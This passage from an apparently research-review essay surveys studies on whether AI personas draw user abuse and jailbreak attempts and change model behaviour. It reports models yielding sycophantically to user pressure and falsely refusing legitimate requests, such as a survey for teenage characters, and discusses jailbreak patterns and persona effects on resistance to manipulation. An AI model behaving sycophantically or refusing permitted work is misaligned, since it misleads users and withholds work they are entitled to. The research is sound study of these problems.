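One reply to UNESCO is that a female label may change the kind of abuse more than the amount. In the conversations that Cercas Curry and colleagues collected, sexual harassment, sexism and insults to intelligence were common with all three systems, but Alana received more of the sexual and sexist abuse and the ungendered CarbonBot more of the insults to intelligence. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) reports a small example of gendered abuse. A group of visitors to a cathedral kept straying off topic with a robot that had a female-sounding voice, and when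 it ended the conversation, one of them called it "a whore". The same visitor might have insulted a male-voiced robot differently, but there was no such robot for comparison.

The game results support a similar reply. Replacing a female label with a male one reduced exploitation but increased distrust. Players defected in about 60% of choices against male-labelled AI and 45% against female-labelled AI, so a company that cared only about cooperation would choose the female label.

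The kind of abuse still matters. Cercas Curry and colleagues' graders rated 53% of attacks on intelligence as mild, but only 37% of sexual harassment and 17% of sexism. Replacing sexual insults with remarks about stupidity could therefore make abuse less severe even if the number of abusive messages stayed the same. UNESCO was also mainly concerned about women rather than machines, and sexually harassing a female-voiced assistant seems more likely to affect how people treat women than complaining about a chatbot's intelligence does. However, neither the chat logs nor the game measured how participants later treated women.

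The argument also applies less directly to current text chatbots than to voice assistants. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 46.6% of regular users perceived language models as having no gender, 25.1% as more male than female, and 15.7% as more female than male. Users may therefore not see a chatbot as female by default if it has no assigned gender, although a voice, a name or a companion role could lead them to perceive one.

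### Abuse and attempts to get forbidden output

Insulting a chatbot is different from trying to make it produce something its designers have forbidden. A user who calls an assistant stupid may want nothing from it, and a user seeking instructions for a weapon may be polite. Exploiting a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't involve persuasion either.

Zeng and colleagues found evidence of this separation in their conversations. They compared a list of phrases for detecting insults, threats and jailbreaks (instructions meant to make a model ignore its rules) with the moderation tool, which looks for harmful content. The tool's harassment and hate categories flagged only about 10% of the messages that the list flagged. The researchers also checked a sample of messages that these categories flagged but the list did not, and only 8% attacked the assistant. Most of the rest asked it for toxic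 content, such as racist jokes.

Jailbreaks were concentrated in users' first messages, whereas insults and threats accumulated as conversations went on. This suggests that many jailbreaks are planned, while insults often come from frustration during the conversation. Many users also pasted jailbreaks that others had written, and 6,403 flagged jailbreak messages contained only 2,199 different texts. A user who pastes the same text into one model after another is probably paying little attention to the persona.

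Harassment and attempts to get forbidden replies overlap mainly in sexual messages. If an assistant's rules forbid explicit content, a sexual remark may be both. A female persona that attracts more sexual attention could therefore face more such attempts. The studies of gendered treatment did not measure requests for malware or weapons, so they give no reason to expect more of those.

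## Do youth, playfulness and humanlikeness invite abuse?

There is less evidence on youth, playfulness and humanlikeness than on gender. None of the studies described here varies only a chatbot's apparent age and counts the abuse that follows. Findings on humanlikeness seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers have studied two different things under similar names. Most work on playfulness examines how a bot replies to insults. Those replies may affect whether the abuse continues, but they cannot explain why it started.

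### Youth

The study people most often connect with youth took place in a school. Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering (2008), in *When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom*, gave 59 pupils aged 14 and 15 access to Joan, a chatbot that could help with a geography assignment on finding the best site for a new hospital in San Francisco. Joan was used by 25 pupils on the first day and 26 on the second, but the logs do not show how many used it on both days.

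Only 38 of the 745 exchanges were about the assignment. The researchers classed 116 of the pupils' comments, about 16% of the total, as unacceptable at school because they were sexually explicit or flirtatious, contained swear words, or mentioned drugs or violence. The 52 sexually explicit comments (7% of the total) came from 11 of the 25 users on the first day and 10 of the 26 on the second.

These figures provide little evidence about young personas, because only the users were young. Joan looked about 30, wore formal clothes and had the role of an expert geographer. Veletsianos and colleagues concluded that this appearance did not noticeably restrain the pupils, but they had no second version of Joan to compare, so they could not tell whether a teenage one would have been treated worse. They suggested, but did not test, making such agents more teacher-like with a title such as "Ms." or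 "Dr.", a stated occupation or glasses. Since Joan was already a formally dressed adult, this suggestion is more about authority than age.

The setting may explain much of the behaviour. Teachers could not read the conversations, so pupils risked little by being rude. Frustration with Joan's poor answers was probably a minor cause, since pupils reacted negatively to only about 8% of them. One such answer, to a question about map overlays, was "Try telling them your feelings." The researchers wondered whether abuse would fall if pupils knew their teacher would receive a transcript, which a school could easily test without changing the persona.

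A second hint comes from Kuki, a chatbot drawn as a young woman in the style of Japanese anime. Around 30% of Kuki's conversations reportedly contained abuse, compared with about 5% of interactions with Alexa (New Statesman, 2021). The magazine suggested that stereotypes of young East Asian women might play a part. But Kuki's character combines youth, gender and ethnicity, so the overall rate of abuse can't be used to separate their effects.

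Such percentages also depend on how people count. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) report in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* that more than 10% of conversations with one social chatbot on Alexa devices were offensive, twice the magazine's figure for Alexa. The gap between Kuki and Alexa may simply reflect differences in who uses them, which mostly explained the even larger gaps between language models in Zeng and colleagues' data.

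Other related experiments don't answer the question. All three versions of Silvervarg and colleagues' maths agent looked like a child and differed only in gender. Researchers have also shown pupils younger and older teaching agents and asked which ones they preferred, but a pupil could like a young agent best and still tease it the most.

The user view predicts that people provoke young characters more freely, but this remains a guess until someone tests it directly. People may instead hold back because a young character seems vulnerable. Teenagers could also respond differently from adults, because they would see a young persona as a peer.

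### Humanlikeness

How much a chatbot looks or talks like a person is distinct from how much a user believes that it thinks and feels, which psychologists call mind attribution. The two often go together, but a user may find a bot's conversation entirely natural and still be sure that it feels nothing.

In 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, users were more verbally aggressive and made more sexual comments when the bot's behaviour appeared more humanlike. Nobody varied that behaviour deliberately, so it may not have caused the abuse. Provocative users might have drawn livelier answers from the bot, making it seem more human. Users might also have stayed longer in lively conversations and so had more time to misbehave.

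Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, found that the less mind participants attributed to a virtual robot, the more aggressively they responded to it. This seems to run against the idea that humanlikeness invites abuse. The study also varied how humanlike the robot was and whether participants were first prompted to think about power. Humanlikeness by itself did not predict abuse, but the less humanlike robot received significantly less abuse from participants who had thought about power.

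These results are compatible, because the Cleverbot finding concerns how the bot behaved and the robot finding concerns what users believed about the robot. People may find a bot more entertaining to insult when it answers like a person, and they have less reason to stop if they are convinced it feels nothing. Users might therefore treat a system worst when it talks like a person but they see it as just a machine.

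People may also attribute less mind to a robot because they already want to abuse it. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, point out that before people hurt someone, they tend to see the victim as slightly less able to think and feel, which lets them keep thinking well of themselves. Participants who wanted to insult the robot may likewise have persuaded themselves that it had no mind.

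Keijsers and colleagues tested the effect of believing that a robot has a mind by varying how they described the robot to participants. In an online experiment, 193 participants read about someone mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off after it had asked to stay on. One introduction described a robot with its own personality, proud of its past demonstrations and a little nervous about its first experiment. The other described a machine that only appeared to be conscious and had felt neither excited nor nervous. In a second experiment, the researchers introduced participants to a physical robot, described as either able or unable to think and feel, and then gave them an opportunity to humiliate it.

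Participants who heard that the robot had a mind found abusing it less acceptable, but they were no less likely to mistreat it. One experiment could miss a small effect on behaviour, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who disapprove of abuse will refrain from it.

Keijsers and colleagues' explanation is that bullying is meant to hurt or humiliate, which makes sense only if the target can feel hurt or humiliated. Believing that a robot has a mind therefore makes it more rewarding to bully, even though it also gives people a reason to protect it. They cite interviews with children who had abused a humanoid robot in a shopping mall. Most of the children saw the robot as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings.

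The earlier robot experiments that Keijsers and colleagues review are just as mixed. People hesitated longer before harming a simple bug-like robot after reading a description of its personality, and robots with names reportedly suffered less abuse than nameless ones when they malfunctioned. In one experiment, people took longer to switch off a robot that acted both intelligent and agreeable. In another, a robot's protest against being switched off made people hesitate longer if the robot had not behaved socially before. Designers therefore cannot assume that a name and a personality will protect a system from abuse or invite it. Hesitating to damage a physical object is also quite different from hesitating to type an insult, which takes little effort and breaks nothing.

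### Playfulness and replies to abuse

A bot can attract sexual remarks without flirting. De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, describes an anonymous user who swore at Jabberwacky, a chatbot built for entertainment. The bot mildly rebuked the user and then asked whether they liked cake. The user turned this question into the start of a long sexual conversation, although the bot had said nothing sexual. One conversation cannot show whether the bot's light tone encouraged the user or whether the user would have treated a stern bot the same way.

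Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) compared replies to abuse more systematically in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*. They wrote 109 messages typical of the harassment they had found in real conversations, such as sexual questions, insults and demands. They sent these to commercial assistants, older chatbots and experimental systems, and collected 2,441 replies. They then recruited 472 crowd workers, some of whom they later excluded, to rate how acceptable each reply would be in a workplace.

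Polite refusals scored highest of 12 kinds of reply, at 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jokes came third, at 0.43, while flirtation and insulting the user back came last, at 0.34 each. Raters aged 25 to 34 ranked jokes second and those aged 45 and over ranked them last, but these age comparisons used only 190 raters. Jokes ranked higher after a question about the bot's gender or sexuality than after a sexual comment.

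Flirtation scored low partly because of the study's method. Cercas Curry and Rieser tried to remove careless or unsuitable raters by excluding people who usually rated the sexual replies of adult chatbots highly, which probably also removed some people who sincerely had no objection to a flirtatious bot. The workplace standard also fits an office assistant better than a companion bot, whose users may have chosen it because it flirts.

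These ratings measure what onlookers find appropriate, and a reply can seem appropriate without stopping the abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge this and call for tests with real users. They describe an experiment by Chin and Yi that compared avoidant, empathetic and counterattacking replies and recorded users' emotions, in the hope that feelings such as guilt would eventually stop the abuse. But Chin and Yi told their participants to abuse the bot. People who insult a bot on instruction have no habit of abuse to give up, and they may feel guilty for different reasons than people who do it for fun.

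Li and colleagues ran the more useful test, on people who had chosen to be offensive. Over three months in 2020, they collected more than 13,000 offensive conversations between Alexa users and their social chatbot. When a user said something offensive, the bot picked one kind of reply and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then checked whether the user was offensive again.

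| The bot's reply | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|
| Asks why the user said it | 95% |
| Politely declines to discuss it | 92% |
| Points out that the remark is inappropriate, then changes the subject | 47% |
| Politely declines, then changes the subject | 47% |
| Sympathises and apologises, then changes the subject | 43% |

Changing the subject, for instance by asking about the user's favourite musician, roughly halved the share of conversations with another offence. The tone of the reply changed that share by at most four percentage points. Li and colleagues do not say how the bot chose between replies, but the groups in the table are almost equal in size, as expected if the choice was random. The effect of changing the subject is too large to be due to chance.

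Offensive users who got only a polite refusal almost always offended again in their next message. Those who were also offered a new subject and still offended again took about seven turns to do so. Their lower rate of offending is more impressive because their longer conversations gave them more opportunities to offend. This does not show that they regretted anything, since a question about music gives people something else to talk about, which a refusal alone does not.

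A bare polite refusal did almost nothing to stop real users, though it resembles the kind of reply that crowd raters liked best. Deflection, in which the bot deliberately changes the topic, came only sixth in the ratings. The two versions of deflection do not match exactly, because the raters' example was the rather curt "We were discussing you, not me." Still, a company that chose its replies by ratings alone could easily pick one that sounds right but does little to stop abuse.

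Li and colleagues could not test jokes, because the rules of the Amazon competition they had entered required them to keep customers satisfied. They did not test flirtation either, so it remains unknown whether a playful bot prolongs abuse by joking about it. Asking users why they had said something offensive kept the conversation on the offence, and nearly all of them repeated it. A joke about the remark would also keep the conversation on the offence, so it might work no better than a bare refusal unless the bot then changed the subject.

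Li and colleagues warn, much as UNESCO has about female voice assistants, that if a bot changes the subject without ever objecting to abuse, users may conclude that abuse will go unnoticed in real life too. But in their study, bots that called the remark inappropriate before changing the subject did about as well as those that only declined to discuss it. This suggests that a company could have its assistant object to abuse without making further abuse noticeably more likely.

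### The missing experiment on attempts

None of the studies described here randomly assigns users to different AI personas and counts how often they try to obtain forbidden output. None compares how users of current companion bots test the limits of different characters. Counts of abuse are a poor substitute, although abuse and attempts to obtain such output can overlap. For example, Veletsianos and colleagues thought one pupil who kept asking Joan rude questions was exploring what the agent could be made to say, though they admit they could not know the pupils' intentions.

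A better experiment would use one model, with one set of safety rules, behind several personas. Each new user would get one at random and keep it. The users would need to have come to the service for their own reasons, like those in Li and colleagues' study, since people paid or told to attack a chatbot will do so whatever its persona. Eight personas could cover every combination of two apparent ages, a playful or formal manner, and a humanlike or plainly mechanical presentation, and a ninth group would use the model without a persona. The younger personas should still be adults, because a childlike one might attract sexual messages.

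Playfulness is the hardest cue to isolate, because it shows mainly in the replies, and a playful model may also yield more easily. The researchers could therefore analyse first messages separately. Before sending these, users would have seen only a name, a picture and a prewritten greeting, so any difference between the groups would have to come from those cues. Zeng and colleagues also found most jailbreaks in first messages. Later messages would show the combined effect of the persona and the model's replies.

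The coders who classify the messages should not know which persona received them, so the researchers would remove the bot's replies and replace its name wherever a user had typed it. The coders would record insults, sexual remarks and attempts to obtain forbidden output as separate categories, using definitions fixed in advance.

Such an experiment would need many users, because attempts are probably rare. Suppose that formal personas attract 8 attempts per 1,000 conversations and playful ones 12, the same invented rates as in the earlier example of two personas. With one conversation per user, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

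n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.008 and 0.012. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result is about 9,700 users per group, or 19,400 in all. The same 19,400 people could serve for all three cues, because half of them would see each version of each cue, but the group without a character would be extra. In a class like Joan's, with about 50 conversations, the expected number of attempts would be less than one.

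A popular chatbot could reach these numbers within months, and the results could affect its design. If playful personas attracted more insults but no more manipulation attempts, better replies to abuse might be enough. If they also attracted more manipulation attempts, the company would need to know how often those attempts succeeded before deciding whether to keep the persona.

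## Does a gender or age label change how a model responds?

Researchers can measure how easily a model yields by sending it the same requests many times and changing only the gender or age of the character it plays. This doesn't require the thousands of users needed to count manipulation attempts. In such tests, the labels change some answers, but their effect on refusals and sycophancy varies from model to model and doesn't always follow the stereotype.

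A gender or age label is part of a model's persona only if it describes the model's own character. "You are a woman" gives the model a persona, "I am a woman" describes the user, and a question about a woman describes someone else. Any of the three can change a reply, for different reasons. Two related findings concern labels that are not part of a persona. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that naming a demographic group can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), the age and gender of people in a scenario were not the main influence on what models chose.

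### Romantic companions

In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) used system prompts to tell five of Meta's Llama models to adopt the identity of the user's husband, boyfriend, wife, girlfriend or partner. The baseline had no system prompt. The researchers then described abusive things the user had done to the companion, such as pushing and shoving it, and controlling ones, such as getting upset when it didn't answer messages promptly.

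In the sycophancy test, the model had to say whether each situation was abusive (or controlling), and the right answer was always yes. Each question came in three versions: without a hint, with the user suggesting the right answer, and with the user suggesting the wrong one. The published score compares the model's accuracy across all three, but the accuracy without a hint cancels out, which leaves

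score = (R − W) / (R₀ − W₀) − 1

where R and W are the companion's accuracy after right and wrong hints, and R₀ and W₀ are the baseline's. Suppose a companion is correct 90% of the time after right hints and 60% after wrong ones, while the plain model manages 85% and 65%. The gaps are 30 and 20 points, so the score is 0.5, meaning that hints moved the companion 50% more than the plain model. A score of 0 means no difference from the plain model, and −1 means that hints had no effect at all.

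Both Llama 3 models followed hints more with a persona than without one, especially about controlling behaviour. On that topic, male companions followed hints the most and female companions the least, the opposite of what Grogan and colleagues had expected. The three older Llama 2 models followed hints less with a persona, and this effect was stronger in larger models.

The Llama 2 result is hard to interpret because these models often gave no usable answer, usually by refusing. The table shows how often this happened with the questions about abuse.

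| Model | No persona | Female | Male | Gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16% | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 11% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1% | 27% | 27% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The score leaves out unanswered questions, so for female companions on Llama 2 13B it is based on about 5% of the questions. In the table, having a romantic persona at all also seems to have affected these models far more than the persona's gender did. Llama 2 13B left 11% of the questions unanswered without a persona and at least 87% with one, while its male and female companions differed by only 8 points.

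The Llama 3 result has weaknesses too. The score rises as much when a companion follows correct hints as when it follows wrong ones, although only following wrong hints is yielding. If hints barely change the plain model's answers, the score's denominator is close to zero, and a small change produces a very large score. The significance tests compare the average score with zero, so they can show that personas differ from no persona but not that male companions differ from female ones.

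On questions about control, male companions on Llama 3 gave way much less when the prompt also described the user as a man than when it described the user as a woman or did not describe the user. Even for these two models, then, the results don't support a general claim that male companions are easier to sway.

Grogan and colleagues also asked the companions which emotion they associated with each situation. In one version, the companions chose from a list that included emotions people stereotypically associate with men, such as anger, or with women, such as sympathy. The researchers measured how much more often a companion chose emotions matching its gender than the plain model did. If 20% of the plain model's choices were stereotypically female and 25% of a girlfriend's were, the score would be 0.25, because the share increased by a quarter.

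The companions did not consistently follow the stereotypes. In response to abuse, female companions on average chose fewer stereotypically female emotions than the plain model. The genders differed most clearly in Llama 3 70B, where male companions chose anger at abuse more often than female and gender-neutral companions, who chose distress more often. When the model could name any emotion, husbands answered with anger more often than boyfriends did, so the relationship label also mattered.

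### Submissive answers and submissive behaviour

A questionnaire produced a more stereotypical result. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave three small models (GPT-5-nano, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 9B) 300 characters that differed in race, gender, income and age. Each model answered the Submissive Behaviour Scale in character, rating statements such as "I agree that I am wrong, even though I know I'm not." Possible scores range from 16 to 80.

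All three models gave more submissive answers when playing women than when playing men. Among White characters, the gap was 2.6 to 4.1 points. Averaging the published estimates over all five racial groups gives a smaller gap of 1.5 to 2.3 points. Income made a larger difference than gender, with lower-income characters scoring 4 to 9 points above middle-income ones. In two of the models, characters aged 65 and over scored about 2 points higher than those aged 20 to 24, the youngest group.

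A model that describes its character as submissive won't necessarily give in to a user. On Llama 3, the female companions gave in the least, the opposite of what the questionnaire results would suggest. The two studies used different models, so their results are only loosely comparable, but the mismatch is a reason to test a persona under pressure rather than rely on a personality questionnaire.

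### Gender and refusals

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 16 models how 15 kinds of people would judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. Averaged over models and tasks, the false refusal rate was almost the same for "a woman" (4.5%) and "a man" (4.3%). It was about 8% for a transgender woman or man and 14.7% for a Black person, the highest of the 15.

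On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.3% of requests that mentioned a persona and none of those that didn't. Some of these refusals may occur because the model avoids generalising about what a group finds offensive. The usual persona prompt, which tells the model to play a member of the group, doesn't require it to generalise, so it might cause fewer refusals.

In Liu, Feng and colleagues' *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2026), four Chinese models did have to play characters. The researchers told them to speak exactly like a given person, then asked them to say something about each of 240 social groups. Six versions of the request ranged from "say something good" to "say something toxic". They collected three replies to each combination and counted a refusal only if the model refused all three times. Unlike the false refusals above, refusing a request for toxic remarks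 is what a designer would usually want.

| Model | Requests that female characters refused significantly more often |
|---|---|
| Qwen | bad, negative, harmful, toxic |
| DeepSeek | bad, negative, toxic |
| Hunyuan | neutral, harmful, toxic |
| Ernie | harmful |

In total, 11 of the 24 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, all in the same direction, where chance alone would produce about one. Female characters seem to have made these models slightly harder to misuse. But the study had about 369,000 replies per model, enough to make even a very small difference significant. The characters came from a list based on real people and included groups such as "female businesspersons" and "male global politicians". If the men on the list were better known for harsh language, the difference may reflect that more than gender.

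Describing a character as bad had a much larger effect in some models. Liu and colleagues scored the toxicity of replies with an automated tool and compared each persona with the same model's default. On requests for toxic remarks, the persona "a hateful person" raised Qwen's typical score about ninefold. Hunyuan, which refused most often, stayed within about 1.3 times its default even as "a horrible person". Ernie's score rose more than fortyfold with one persona, mainly because its default was close to zero.

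### Refusals for teenage characters

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) created 627 fictional women for *Can AI Understand What We Cannot Say?* and had each model answer a 20-item questionnaire about abortion stigma three times as each woman. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 21 of the 35 characters aged 15 to 18 (60.0%), but for only 14 of the 212 aged 19 to 24 (6.6%).

The 60% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 35 teenage characters. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 74%, compared with 4% to 11% for the older group. The intervals are far apart, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

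Education explains part of the teenagers' higher refusal rate. To keep the characters plausible, the researchers gave no teenager a degree and at most seven of them "some college". The model refused for 61% of all characters who had not finished high school, 35% of those who had finished but gone no further, and 4% of those with some college. If seven of the 35 teenagers had some college and only education mattered, we would expect 10 to 17 refusals, depending on how many of the others had finished high school. The model actually refused for 21. Even the expected range is probably too high, because the rates include the teenagers' own refusals.

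Some refusal messages gave age as the reason, stating that the prompt "involves a minor". Others gave the topic of abortion or the stigmatising answer options as the reason. Youth was not the only trigger, since the model also refused for 34% of characters aged 40 and over.

These refusals look like a safety filter reacting to a combination of words. The model sometimes declined to fill in a legitimate questionnaire, so these were false refusals. They don't show that a youthful persona resists manipulation, because nobody was trying to manipulate the model. A model that won't discuss abortion as a 16-year-old might still agree with a user's false claims about history.

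The refusals were also inconsistent. Across all ages, the model refused at least once for 107 characters but refused all three times for only 17. For the other 90, repeating the survey was enough to get an answer.

The effect also appeared in only one model. In the revised version of the study, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 70B, Gemma 4B and OSS-20B never refused. An age label could still change a model's answers. In the first version, Sharma and colleagues found that three of the five models gave teenage characters higher overall stigma than characters aged 19 to 24, a difference absent from the original survey of real women.

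### Are the labels a minor factor?

If the minor-factor view is right, changing the model should matter more than changing the persona. For four of these studies, the table compares the largest gap between models with the gap between gender or age labels. The between-model figures for false refusals and aggression are averages of the published results.

| Measure | Largest gap between models | Gap between labels |
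|---|---|---|
| False refusals (Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues) | 45 points | 0.2 points between woman and man |
| Unanswered questions about abuse, female companions (Grogan and colleagues) | 95 points | up to 8 points between female and male companions |
| Refused surveys (Sharma and colleagues) | 17 points | 53 points between ages 15–18 and 19–24, in one model |
| Aggression questionnaire, scored 29 to 145 (Wang and colleagues) | 8 points | 5 to 8 points between women and men; 5 to 20 points between ages 20–24 and 65 or over |

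The first two rows support the view that gender is a minor factor. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the two most extreme of many models against only two labels. But all 15 of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' personas span only about 10 points, less than a quarter of the gap between models. Models also differ widely in sycophancy. In Shah and colleagues' study of the effects of agreeable characters, the 13 small models scored from 0.12 to 1.00 without a persona, on a scale from 0 to 1.

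The other two rows count against the view. In Llama 3.1 8B, the age label changed the refusal rate more than switching among the six models did. On the aggression questionnaire, the gender label affected scores about as much as the choice of model did, and the age label sometimes affected them more. The questionnaire result is less surprising, because the questionnaire asks the model to describe its character, and a model playing a 20-year-old should answer differently than when it plays a 70-year-old.

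Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. Llama 2 13B left more questions about abuse unanswered when assigned the persona of a woman than that of a man, while Llama 2 7B did the reverse.

None of these studies tests gender or age labels on the leading models of late 2026. The closest is Sharma and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, which involved no pressure. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) did apply pressure, but it compared models rather than personas. It sent 60 models the same conversations, in which a user insists, begs, flatters or grieves. Newer models yielded less, and a model's general capability had a correlation of −0.64 to −0.69 with how often it yielded.

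Repeating those conversations with only the character's gender or age changed would directly test the effect of each label. The youngest character should be about 20, so that refusals triggered by a filter for minors aren't counted as resistance to manipulation.

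## Do assigned personality traits make a model easier to sway?

Persona prompts usually specify more of a character's personality than a gender or age label does. They might ask for a patient tutor or a sarcastic friend. Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness seems the most likely of these to make a model easy to sway, because agreeable people tend to avoid conflict.

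In most of the small models researchers have tested, agreeable personas are more sycophantic than disagreeable ones. But agreeable personas are usually less sycophantic than the same model with no persona, and they often resist harmful requests better than disagreeable personas do.

### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

Shah and colleagues gave their models descriptions of characters, such as a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse or an investor who buys failing factories and strips their assets, but did not tell the models how agreeable to be. Each model filled in a 40-item questionnaire about every character, with ten items each on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, and the researchers rescaled the answers to a score from 0 to 1. The model also played each character and replied to 4,950 opinions on 33 topics, from diet to immigration.

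In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Three of the remaining models provide little evidence either way. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with every opinion, whichever character it played. Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B all gave most characters similar agreeableness scores, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 in nine of the other ten models. These three may not have interpreted the questionnaire well enough to distinguish between characters.

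GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, is a clearer exception, because its more agreeable characters were less sycophantic (r = −0.48). But the choice of character hardly mattered, since the agreeable half scored 0.395 and the other half 0.410. The correlation is fairly strong only because the scores vary so little. Shah and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist the link between agreeableness and sycophancy, but a small difference in one model of this size is weak evidence about larger ones.

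The paper's abstract overstates the largest effect. It gives d = 2.33 for SmolLM3 3B, whereas the results list 0.46 for that model. The largest value in the results is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B.

### Less sycophantic than the plain assistant

However, in all nine models where agreeable characters were more sycophantic than disagreeable ones, the average character was less sycophantic than the same model with no persona. The table shows four of these models and two models outside this group, with sycophancy scored from 0 to 1.

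| Model | No persona | Less agreeable half of characters | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, agreeable characters were about nine times as sycophantic as the others, but the plain model was about four times as sycophantic as the agreeable characters. The straight line that best fits this model's results is

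sycophancy = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness

For a character with the average agreeableness of 0.46, the line gives a score of 0.05, which matches the observed average. For a character with the maximum agreeableness of 1, it gives 0.24, still well below the plain model's 0.36. The line is only a rough guide, since it gives impossible negative scores for very disagreeable characters.

By the same calculation, however, a very agreeable persona could make OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic than it is without a persona. Its line (−0.03 + 0.23 × agreeableness) reaches the plain model's 0.12 at an agreeableness of about 0.65, little more than one standard deviation above the average character.

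On this evidence, developers can make Llama 3.1 8B less sycophantic by assigning it almost any character, ideally a less agreeable one, but almost any character made Gemma 3 1B more sycophantic. Shah and colleagues recommend adding an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to agreeable personas, though they did not test this.

### What the agreement score measures

Low scores may show that a model is contrarian rather than resistant to flattery or pressure. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.05 when playing a character, which means it disagreed with nearly every opinion, though some were quite reasonable, such as that remote work is more productive than office work. The scores therefore do not necessarily support Shah and colleagues' suggestion that a detailed character helps a model hold its position. A stricter test would also present the opposite of each opinion and count how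 often the same character agreed with both.

The characters also differed in more than agreeableness. A therapist and an asset-stripper will disagree about welfare and business ethics, so some of the difference between them may depend on which character already agreed with the opinions.

The researchers told the models to begin each reply with one of four phrases, from "AGREE" to "DISAGREE", and software scored the reply by that phrase. If the phrase was missing, the software searched the reply for keywords, and it discarded replies it still could not classify. Models may break this format more often when they speak in character, which could distort the comparison with the plain assistant. The paper refers readers to an appendix for a check against human judgement, but the appendix contains only the scoring rules.

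Shah and colleagues also combine sycophancy and agreeableness in a measure they call the trait-truthfulness gap:

gap = (character's sycophancy − plain model's sycophancy) × (1 + agreeableness)

They intended the last factor to count extra sycophancy more heavily in agreeable characters. But most characters were less sycophantic than the plain model, and for them the factor has the opposite effect. Suppose two characters both score 0.30 below the plain model on sycophancy, one with an agreeableness of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their gaps are −0.57 and −0.33, so the more agreeable character looks more truthful even though both agreed with users equally often.

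### Personality or plain instructions?

Personas also raised or lowered sycophancy in tests with factual questions and a newer model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about common misconceptions, then had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the answers. The model remained accurate on 59.6% of questions without a persona, 81.9% with an "objective" persona, and 8.7% with a strongly sycophantic one.

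The prompts almost guaranteed such differences. The objective persona had instructions to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence, and the sycophantic one had instructions to move towards the user's view. It is more surprising that the plain model gave way so often. Participants who talked with the objective persona found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, so a company that relied on user ratings might reject the persona that was hardest to sway.

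*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also reports that a prompt assigning the model a third-person persona called Andrew improved its resistance to changing sides in a debate by up to 63.8%.

Even a prompt that seems only to describe a character's personality can be hard to distinguish from an instruction. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) described each persona in one sentence. The agreeable persona was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and the disagreeable one was skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. Bose then repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third of Asch's participants went along with the group.

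Bose found that an agreeable persona made Llama 3.3 70B more likely to follow a group, but much of this conformity may have come from the model recognising a well-known experiment and producing the expected result. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 0.4% of trials without a persona and in 46.2% with the agreeable one. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models that Bose tested. When Bose replaced the experiment's lines with invented symbols, Llama's rate with the agreeable persona fell to 3.8%.

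Bose also warns that the persona sentences nearly describe the behaviour they are supposed to cause. In another test, a fictional colleague, who had helped the model beforehand in only some trials, asked it for a large favour. The model always complied when given the agreeable persona and almost never did when given the disagreeable one, whether or not the colleague had helped. A somewhat agreeable person would probably take the earlier help into account, so the model seems to have followed the persona sentence as an order.

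The disagreeable sentence eliminated the model's conformity but barely reduced anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it. Having a persona at all could also matter more than which personality it had. When Bose asked GPT-OSS 120B to divide points between members of two groups, it refused in up to 23.8% of trials without a persona. In the same version of the test, it refused in 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one.

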